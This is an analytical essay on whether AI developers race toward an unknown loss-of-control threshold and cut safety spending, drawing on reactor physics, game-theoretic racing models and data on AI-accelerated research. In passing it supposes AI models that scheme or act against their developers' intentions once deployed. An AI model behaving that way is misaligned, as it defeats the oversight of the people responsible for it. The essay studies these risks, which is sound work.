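# Do capability gains near a critical threshold push AI developers to cut safety spending?

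## What is the claim that developers gain by going near a critical threshold?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, compete to build the most capable AI models. They earn money from these models and spend some money, time and computing power on keeping them safe. Many researchers, including many at these companies, believe that developers could lose control of AI development beyond some unknown level of capability, called the critical threshold.

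One argument about the approach to such a threshold predicts that developers will become more reckless the closer they get. It has three links:

1. Each step toward the critical threshold yields a more valuable model than the last.
2. Developers therefore go closer to the threshold than is safe.
3. They pay for this by cutting safety spending.

The argument joins these claims with "therefore", but each can hold without the others. Models might keep growing more valuable as they approach the threshold, and developers might still stop early out of fear. Developers might go too close without expecting a great profit, because they misjudged the distance or feared a rival. Companies also cut safety where there is no threshold at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give two examples in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most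 incompetent*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers played down flaws in the flight control system of the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both firms remained giants of their industries. A developer might also accept more danger while spending more on safety, like a driver who buys better brakes and then drives faster.

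### Chicago Pile-1

People who worry about a critical threshold often borrow the idea from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new splits that each split causes. The reaction grows if this factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On December 2 Fermi announced that this time the radioactivity would climb without levelling off, and had his team pull a control rod out another twelve inches. The multiplication factor reached 1.0006. Output doubled every two minutes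 for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before Fermi shut the pile down.

The reaction grew slowly because a small share of neutrons emerge late. At a factor of 1.0006, output needs about 1,155 rounds of splitting to double, so two minutes per doubling implies roughly a tenth of a second per round. Most neutrons fly out at the instant of splitting and strike another atom within a thousandth of a second or so. But about 0.65 percent come from the decay of the fragments, seconds or even a minute later, which raises the average. While the factor stays below about 1.0065, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so people have time to push a rod back in. Above that point, which physicists call prompt criticality, the immediate neutrons are enough by themselves and the power grows out of control. Fermi used less than a tenth of the roughly 0.65 percent gap between a working reactor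 and an explosion.

Fermi did this with hardly any of the precautions that a modern inspector would ask for. The pile had no metal vessel or containment building, and school dropouts waiting to be drafted into the military stacked it. General Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had ordered a building outside the city, but construction had fallen behind. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Fermi's understanding protected him and that visible precautions would not have. He knew about the late neutrons, predicted what the pile would do, and went no further. They do not hold him up as a model of caution. Physicists have been wrong about such things: the Castle Bravo bomb test had three times its expected yield because its designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium was inert. They argue that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood his pile.

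The supplement does not discuss budgets or argue that Fermi's team, or any AI developer, spends less on safety as it nears the critical threshold. If anything, Fermi's pile suggests that spending alone can be a misleading measure of safety, since it lacked nearly everything a safety budget usually buys and did not blow up.

The comparison with reactors also supports the claim about rising value less than one might expect. A power reactor is worthless until its factor reaches 1, but at steady power it runs at exactly 1, however much power it produces. Operators let the factor rise slightly above 1 to increase the power, then bring it back. Nobody earns more by holding a reactor at 1.006. Fermi believed he was in a race with Germany, which may be why the Chicago reactor was not built at the safer site, but he still pulled the rod out only as far as he had planned.

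### Who makes the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to this claim in a passage near the end of their book, quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*. They picture AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below: 10 billion dollars, 50 billion, 250 billion, 1.25 trillion. The top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. The passage covers the rising gains and the climb past the point of safety, but it doesn't mention safety spending. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes a "race to the bottom", in which each company lowers its safety standard because the others might, but it doesn't link this to approaching a threshold.

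The fivefold rungs are a questionable assumption. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it plausible that large numbers of fast AI agents, only somewhat smarter than people, could deliver "tons of the benefits" of superintelligence, and more safely. If so, the last rungs add far less than assumed.

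Employees of AI companies have made other parts of the claim. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces the public comments on a July 2026 petition for the ability to slow AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to create better AI reaches a critical point "just like a runaway nuclear chain reaction". He thinks no single actor is willing to stop alone. Gao describes a threshold and a failure to stop, but he does not mention growing profits or safety budgets. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wrote that competition rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk, and that AI systems doing AI research could speed up those dynamics. This is very nearly a claim that the temptation grows as developers approach the threshold. Other commenters raised cuts to safety. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic,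 who does not think the present pace is dangerous, has seen it put pressure on labs "to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton of Google wrote that it "feels like" competition constrains the labs to minimize their work on catastrophic risks.

None of these people makes all three claims, so the full argument is a composite. Hadfield's and Wolverton's remarks are about competition in general, which could reduce safety work at any distance from a threshold. The remarks are also impressions from insiders who had just signed a petition for a way to slow down, not measurements.

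There is better evidence that developers expect to proceed before they are ready. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that researchers are unlikely to understand alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended) well enough in time. Its reasons include competition between companies and the very large benefits that deploying powerful AI could bring.

Still, large gains don't necessarily lead a developer to take unsafe risks, because a catastrophe would wipe out those gains. Much depends on what rivals do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing, which it rejects, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing therefore gives a side more points whatever the other does, but when both race, both end up worse off than if neither had.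 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the same label to the companies behind the petition's signatures.

Carlsmith disputes those payoffs in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), using an example with two countries. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You should probably rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may well not be worth that. Both countries rushing and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. Carlsmith concedes that the argument is weaker if one country thinks the danger is imaginary and rushes regardless.

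### Different things called a threshold

Gao's critical point is the point at which recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems) sustains itself, with each advance leading to enough further advances to keep the process growing. This is the closest counterpart to a multiplication factor of 1, though it is not quite the critical threshold. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the petition that models do more of the work every month and he is not sure "if or where it tops out".

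Self-sustaining improvement and loss of control could arrive in either order. *Book Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in the fictional scenario at the centre of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI research takes off well after humans have lost control. AI systems could also improve one another for some time while people still have the power to stop them.

Company capability thresholds differ from the critical threshold. They are levels of ability that a company sets in writing in advance, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company must add safeguards once a model reaches them. Because a company chooses its own thresholds, it knows where they are and can move them. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that Anthropic changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it finds it cannot meet them. A model may reach a company's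 threshold without anyone losing control, and control could also fail at a level of ability where no company had set a threshold. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, had this mismatch in mind when she signed the petition and warned against "arbitrary thresholds that fail to capture true risk". So when a developer announces that a model has reached one of its written thresholds, outsiders learn something about the model's abilities but rather little about the distance to the critical threshold.

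### A danger point that safety work can move

It is more useful to picture the threshold as a limit that can move than as a fixed line, and Carlsmith (2025) does this in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. He gives every developer a capability frontier, which is the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. (Most writing on AI uses "capability frontier" to mean the ability of the most advanced model that any developer has.) "Safely" can mean any chosen standard, such as a given chance of failure. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range.

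Carlsmith names three factors that bear on this. Safety progress, such as better control over an AI's motivations or fewer opportunities for it to misbehave, widens the safe range of capabilities and makes it easier to reach a given capability safely. Risk evaluation shows where that range ends. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back in the meantime. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a weak flashlight to find the slime and a heat-lamp to melt it harmlessly, and they need the patience to wait until the slime has melted before walking on.

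On this picture, a developer can build a more capable model without increasing the danger. If its models gain ten points on some scale of capability while its safe limit rises by fifteen, it has five more points of room. It can also lose room without deciding to take more risk, if its safety work lags. The limit depends partly on effort and partly on facts that no one can change. Carlsmith attributes these facts to "Nature" and includes among them which training methods produce scheming models by default.

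The same is true of nuclear reactor design. According to the lecture notes *RMBK Boiling Water Reactors & Chernobyl*, from Michigan Technological University, boiling inside the tubes of Chernobyl's type of reactor increased the flow of neutrons, which caused more boiling. Such a reactor could become prompt critical even at low power, and the control rods took time to go in. With the same physics, engineers can instead arrange the materials so that the reaction slows when the reactor overheats, which gives operators a much larger margin for error.

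This is a problem for the three-link argument. If safety work widens the range, a developer can sell more capable models at the same risk, so a greedy developer has a reason to pay for that work. But Carlsmith also argues that developers who fear that rivals will gain power or market share have an incentive to take greater risks, and that careful developers cannot protect anybody from the risks that others take.

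### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is everything that a developer gives up for safety. Much of it never appears in the accounts:

- money, for research, security and outside testers;
- computing power, since a chip that runs a safety experiment cannot train or serve another model in the same hour;
- staff who could have worked on products;
- testing time between the end of training and release;
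- sales lost because safeguards turn customers away, or because the developer delays or withholds a model.

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time that developers give up to make a particular model safe. For example, Carlsmith notes that an AI agent may be less competitive if its developers require it to reason in a form that humans can read.

Time can be the largest sacrifice a developer makes for safety. Carlsmith describes a developer that "burns a lead" by slowing down to work on safety while it is still ahead. It can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. If it continues to be careful after that, it falls behind, even if its safety budget has not changed. Staffing and time can also move in opposite directions, as when a company hires more safety researchers but gives them fewer weeks with each model.

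A cut in safety spending can mean a fall in the amount spent or in the safety share, which is that spending as a fraction of a developer's total money, computing power or staff. The two can diverge quickly when a company is growing. For example, a hypothetical developer might spend 10 billion dollars in all and 500 million on safety, a share of 5 percent, and later spend 50 billion in all and 1.5 billion on safety. Its safety spending would have tripled, but its safety share would have fallen to 3 percent. Keeping the share at 5 percent would have required 2.5 billion. Developers can promise either an amount or a share. OpenAI once pledged 20 percent of its secured computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. According to press reports cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, it did not keep that promise.

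Whether the amount or the share of safety spending matters more depends on the work. A method for detecting deception in a model costs roughly the same to discover whether the company has a million customers or a billion, so the amount matters more for that kind of research. The work of monitoring deployed models grows with every customer and every new agent, so a shrinking share may well mean that more of the models' actions go unchecked.

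## Do models gain more the closer they come to the threshold?

The best argument for ever larger gains near the threshold is arithmetic. Suppose AI helps researchers build better AI, so that each unit of research progress brings k further units. Those bring k² more, then k³, and so on. If k is below 1, the total, S, is 1/(1−k), because everything after the first unit is the same series multiplied by k, which means S = 1 + kS.

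Here k corresponds to a reactor's multiplication factor. The table shows how much one unit of progress yields in total and how much it yields in the first ten rounds, counting the original unit as round one.

| k | Eventual total | Total after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.6 |
| 1 | no limit | 10 |
| 1.01 | no limit | 10.5 |

People expect the last steps before the threshold to be the most profitable because the eventual total grows fastest there. Raising k from 0.50 to 0.51 lifts the total from 2 to about 2.04, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 lifts it from 50 to 100. If profits followed these totals, a developer would have the most to gain just short of the threshold.

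But the ten-round totals rise much more slowly with k, and they hardly change when k passes 1. At k = 0.99, it takes 69 rounds to collect half of the 100 units. In Fermi's pile, 69 rounds took about seven seconds. If each round of AI research is a new generation of models and takes six months, 69 rounds would take more than 34 years, and few companies plan that far ahead. If AI agents could find and apply an improvement every five days, 69 rounds would take about a year. So the size of the temptation depends heavily on how long a round lasts, which the formula leaves out.

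The curve of 1/(1−k) also leaves out the effort needed to raise k, so its steepness doesn't show whether gains accelerate with effort. Suppose a developer keeps halving the gap between k and 1, raising k from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875. Each halving doubles the eventual total output. If every halving takes the same effort, the gains accelerate. If each takes twice as much as the one before, output grows only in proportion to effort. If each takes four times as much, the developer has to quadruple its effort to double its output, which means diminishing returns.

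### Research output and profit

Developers sell models, and a model's price may not rise as fast as the research behind it advances. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd gives perhaps the best evidence that the value of models is rising faster and faster. Excluding Google's Gemini, the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when Todd wrote in 2026.

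Some of that acceleration comes from adding up two companies with different growth rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate moves towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it makes up most of the total.

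Revenue also isn't profit, and competition affects both. Todd expects that if prices differ from what the models are worth to customers, they will be lower, because competition from open-source models is fierce. If three developers make the same advance in the same month, their customers may get most of the benefit, whereas a developer that gets there alone could charge much more. This gives developers a reason to hurry, but the reward comes from being ahead of rivals, which could happen far from any threshold.

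### Does AI already speed up AI research?

AI speeds up AI research, though estimates of how much vary with what people count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code being merged into Anthropic's codebase. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

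Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. One extreme case raised in the discussion of Kwa's post is a researcher who spends half their time on work other than coding, and whose projects all need both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, this researcher's output would only double, because they would spend all the time saved on the other work. An eightfold rise in code would mean either that the proportions are not fixed or that much of the extra code is of little use.

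OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar figures on activity, along with estimates of how often the company's agents succeed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises them. Agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over that period, so the rates may have risen simply because researchers learned what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models for users).

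These success rates can't be converted into a value of k, because the tasks that agents still fail at may be minor or may be the ones the next advance depends on. Anthropic's experiments are more directly relevant because they separate carrying out research from choosing it. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world gain, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

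In a second experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

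To test models' judgment, Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. So the models were often useful for catching mistakes, but their suggestions were usually worse than a researcher's good decisions.

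### Is progress itself speeding up?

Faster work matters to the first link only if it produces better models sooner. The most thorough attempt to measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included the models of all developers, it got 1.4.

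METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that qualification when it reported that the company is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

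*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic may each have had the same one-off boost from large-scale training in reasoning, with Anthropic getting it later. OpenAI's progress on a similar public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year but a similar one in late 2025. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration.

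Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lends this some support. Progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, which uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at such conditions. Progress can speed up on the tasks a company trains for without speeding up everywhere, and a self-sustaining process would presumably also need gains on tasks that nobody has trained for.

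The most striking acceleration is in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of its own code that the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models released since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' uncertainty about the next piece of text, expressed as a number of equally likely options, shrank by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

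The commercial value of that is hard to judge. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although almost three years separated them. OpenAI's revenue grew three- or fourfold a year for much of that time, so loss was a poor guide to commercial value then and may be again.

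The sudden change may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it already had. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

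If the fall in loss had made OpenAI's models much more capable, one would expect the trend in the broad indexes to change too, but it has not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation, which METR offers only as a hypothesis. Models may differ in how well they use extra output, so a model that predicts text better may not gain as much from reasoning at length.

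Some forecasters already rely on evidence of this kind. The AI Futures Project built its earlier model around the date of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In its November 2026 "Q3.5 Timelines Update", the group's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Even if this forecast of when AI can do a certain job were perfect, it would not locate the critical threshold.

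### Diminishing returns

Progress can slow down even as AI speeds up research. Suppose each new generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next generation takes twice as much research. If one generation takes 12 months, the next takes 16 and the one after that about 21. If research instead gets twice as fast while the work grows only 1.5-fold, the intervals shrink from 12 months to 9 and then to less than 7, and the total never exceeds 48 months, however many generations follow.

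The dispute over diminishing returns is largely about which of these two cases is closer to the truth. The data from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly cover how much faster research has become, with much less on how quickly good ideas are getting harder to find. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model that directly addresses whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

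Anthropic describes several ways progress could level off. The exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. More data and computing power may not give models the judgment of a great researcher. Chip factories and electricity grids may not expand fast enough. An agent can write an experiment in minutes, but running it may tie up many chips for weeks, and a thousand agents with their own experiments have to share the same chips.

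Better algorithms make up for some of the shortage of chips, since they let a developer do more with the chips it has. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks these efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration. But if finding better algorithms takes big experiments, the shortage would slow that work too.

People can be the bottleneck too. The part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole can go, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI takes over 80 percent of the work and does it instantly, the whole can go at most five times as fast, because the other 20 percent takes as long as before. At 90 percent the limit is ten times, and at 99 percent it is a hundred. Anthropic's engineers already produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

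The limit on the speed-up is 1/(1−p), where p is the share of the work that AI does, so it has the same form as the research sum. This supports the first link in one respect, since automating the last few percent would bring the largest speed-ups. But the last few percent are probably also the hardest to automate. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas the study sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

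Anthropic considers a stall unlikely. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work that Claude does well. Judgment may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. Anthropic also says that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, and that it has not seen the curve bend. The absence of a bend is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an S-curve looks like an exponential until shortly before it bends.

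Some well-informed people expect a much longer wait. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The AI Futures Project had much of the same public evidence when it forecast that AI would replace the best AI researchers in 2027. The gap is wide even allowing for the different milestones, and measurements so far are too coarse to resolve the disagreement.

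### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Physicists can measure a reactor's k by counting neutrons, and they can find the critical point, where k equals 1, without reaching it. They place a steady source of neutrons in a pile that is still below critical, and the number of neutrons settles at a level proportional to 1/(1−k). As they add fuel, the count climbs. They plot one divided by the count against the amount of fuel and extend the line to zero, which marks the critical point.

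One could try the same with AI research. If METR's estimate of 1.9 is the value of 1/(1−k), then k is about 0.47. METR's lowest and highest alternatives, 1.1 and 2.9, give 0.09 and 0.66. But even a precise estimate would not establish k. If a company bought a tool that doubled its researchers' speed but never improved, its measured speed-up would be 2, and the formula would give k = 0.5. The true k would be zero, because no improvement would lead to another. To know k, the company would have to measure how much of each advance came from the one before it, and nobody has found a way to do that.

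The physics of uranium fission also stays the same from one round to the next, so k changes only when something changes the pile, such as an operator moving a rod or the fuel heating up. In AI research, every new model could change k, and so could a shortage of chips or a run of bad ideas, so k might rise above 1 for a year and then fall back. A reactor becomes uncontrollable at a k of about 1.0065, but no one has a comparable figure for AI.

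Developers can measure pretraining loss in the same way from one model to the next. But when OpenAI published its loss curve, Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Developers could therefore measure loss accurately without knowing which level marked a critical threshold.

Companies can find it hard to tell whether they have crossed even the thresholds they set themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data. A developer deciding whether to take another step has no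 such marker for the critical threshold, and its gains so far would look much the same whether the next step led to a plateau or to a runaway process.

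## How close to an unknown threshold would profit-seeking developers go?

A developer that cannot see the critical threshold can still compare what the next step would earn with the chance that it ends in disaster. Economists measure that chance with the hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard over a period adds up to H, the probability of disaster in that period is 1 − e^(−H). In Li Gan's example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year totals 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of disaster.

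In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use hazard rates to work out where two competing firms would stop advancing their technology. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and they cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard depends on the leading firm's technology, and a disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Stopping removes the danger, even though the firms go on selling what they have built. This is equivalent to a threshold at an unknown point, which the firms can cross only by advancing. They know how likely the threshold is to lie in each stretch ahead.

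### A rule for stopping

In this model, a firm without a rival keeps going as long as the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress exceeds the hazard rate. Suppose a firm earns $10 billion a year and would continue to earn that forever if it stopped. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the business is worth $200 billion. One more step would raise profits by 3 percent and has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The firm expects to gain about $6 billion and lose about $4 billion, so it takes the step. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the business is worth only $100 billion, and the expected gain and loss fall to about $3 billion and $2 billion, so the firm still takes the step. The discount rate does not affect the decision because it changes the expected gain and loss by the same proportion.

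The table applies the rule to illustrative numbers. The hazard is 0.05 + 0.01t, where t is both time and the level of technology because the firms advance at a constant speed.

| Firm | Proportional gain | Stops at | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, fading gains | 0.20 − 0.02t | t = 5 | 31% |
| Two close rivals, fading gains | 0.29 − 0.02t | t = 8 at the latest | 51% |
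| Monopolist, steady gains | 0.20 | t = 15 | 85% |

In the first case, progress initially raises profits at a rate of 20 percent while the hazard is 5 percent. At t = 5 both rates are 10 percent, and the monopolist stops. By then the cumulative hazard is 0.375, which gives the 31 percent.

The monopolist in the last row differs only in that its gains don't fade, and it goes three times as far. If it survives to t = 15, its profits are about 20 times what they were at the start. Its chance of surviving that long is only 15 percent, but its expected profits have still tripled. So whether gains fade can matter more than whether the developer has a rival, at least with these numbers.

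Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder, with its fivefold rungs, also has steady proportional gains. A firm that cared only about expected profit would climb to the next rung unless the chance of an explosion there was above 80 percent. If gains rose toward the threshold as fast as the hazard, say as 0.20 + 0.01t in the example, the firm would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh rule this out by assuming that the gap between gain and hazard shrinks as technology advances. Their result that firms stop therefore requires the strongest form of the first link in the three-link argument to be false.

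The rule also depends on what a firm thinks it would lose in a disaster. The model includes only the firm's future profits, but a real disaster could kill its owners and everyone else. If the first monopolist in the table counted the disaster as three times as bad as losing its business, it would stop at t = 1, with about a 5 percent chance of disaster. People who run AI companies presumably care about more than profit, so the 31 percent is better read as what a pure profit-maximizer would do than as a forecast.

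### If the danger remains after stopping

Stopping development may not make anyone safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, from state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues because a model already in use has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it runs.

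Fudenberg and Koh consider a variant in which all the danger is of this lasting kind. The firm bears the current hazard whether or not it stops, so it considers only how much the next step would add. A severe hazard that does not rise with technology therefore cannot stop it. The firm stops when its proportional gain falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast the hazard rises with technology and r is the discount rate. The discount rate matters again because the firm is comparing a gain with a permanent increase in danger.

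With the first monopolist's numbers and a discount rate of 0.05, the stopping point moves from t = 5 to about t = 7.1. The chance of disaster by then is about 45 percent, and the firm still faces a hazard of about 0.12 after it stops, so disaster is eventually certain. If the hazard is higher by 0.05 at every level, the monopolist in the original model stops earlier, at t = 3.3, but in this variant it stops later, at about t = 7.8. It already expects to lose the business fairly soon, so it has less to protect.

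Of the paper's results, this one gives the most reason to doubt that fear will slow developers down. AI probably involves both kinds of hazard, but nobody knows in what proportions.

### What a rival adds

Fudenberg and Koh prove that when two firms can see each other, the more advanced one stops between two limits, the lower of which is where a monopolist would stop. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain from its own progress, so the last firm still advancing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

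The upper limit is the point where the hazard of another step outweighs the profit expected by a firm that is level with its rival and always believes the rival is about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the profit because it expects to pull ahead. Past the limit, each firm would want to stop if the other did. Each immediately sees when the other stops, so either can end the race by stopping, and neither goes further.

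In the table's example, the limits are t = 5 and t = 8, so rivalry adds at most 20 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The gap between the limits depends on the kind of competition. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms divide the market according to how far ahead they are. At one setting, the limits are about 1.9 and 3.5, which implies chances of disaster of 44 and 78 percent. In the equilibrium they construct for that setting, both firms go to the upper limit. In another example, progress only lowers each firm's production costs. The limits are then 0.51 and 0.59, and the chances of disaster are 23 and 25 percent. Rivalry is therefore much more dangerous if a small lead in capability wins many customers than if it only lowers costs.

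In the second example, a larger market makes the firms stop earlier. They already earn good margins, so another cost reduction adds proportionally less, and they have more to lose. Growing revenue could make a developer more careful for the same reasons, unless it expects the next model to multiply that revenue again.

### When firms cannot see or trust each other

The analysis so far assumes that each firm knows immediately when the other stops. If the news takes time, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, because its rival is still advancing. Fudenberg and Koh show that with a long enough delay, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever because neither gains by stopping, and disaster is certain. This is the worst of several equilibria, and in others both firms stop. If news travels fast enough, the firms stop in every equilibrium, though perhaps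 late. Each would like the other to stop first, so they hold out past the upper limit, but by less as news gets faster.

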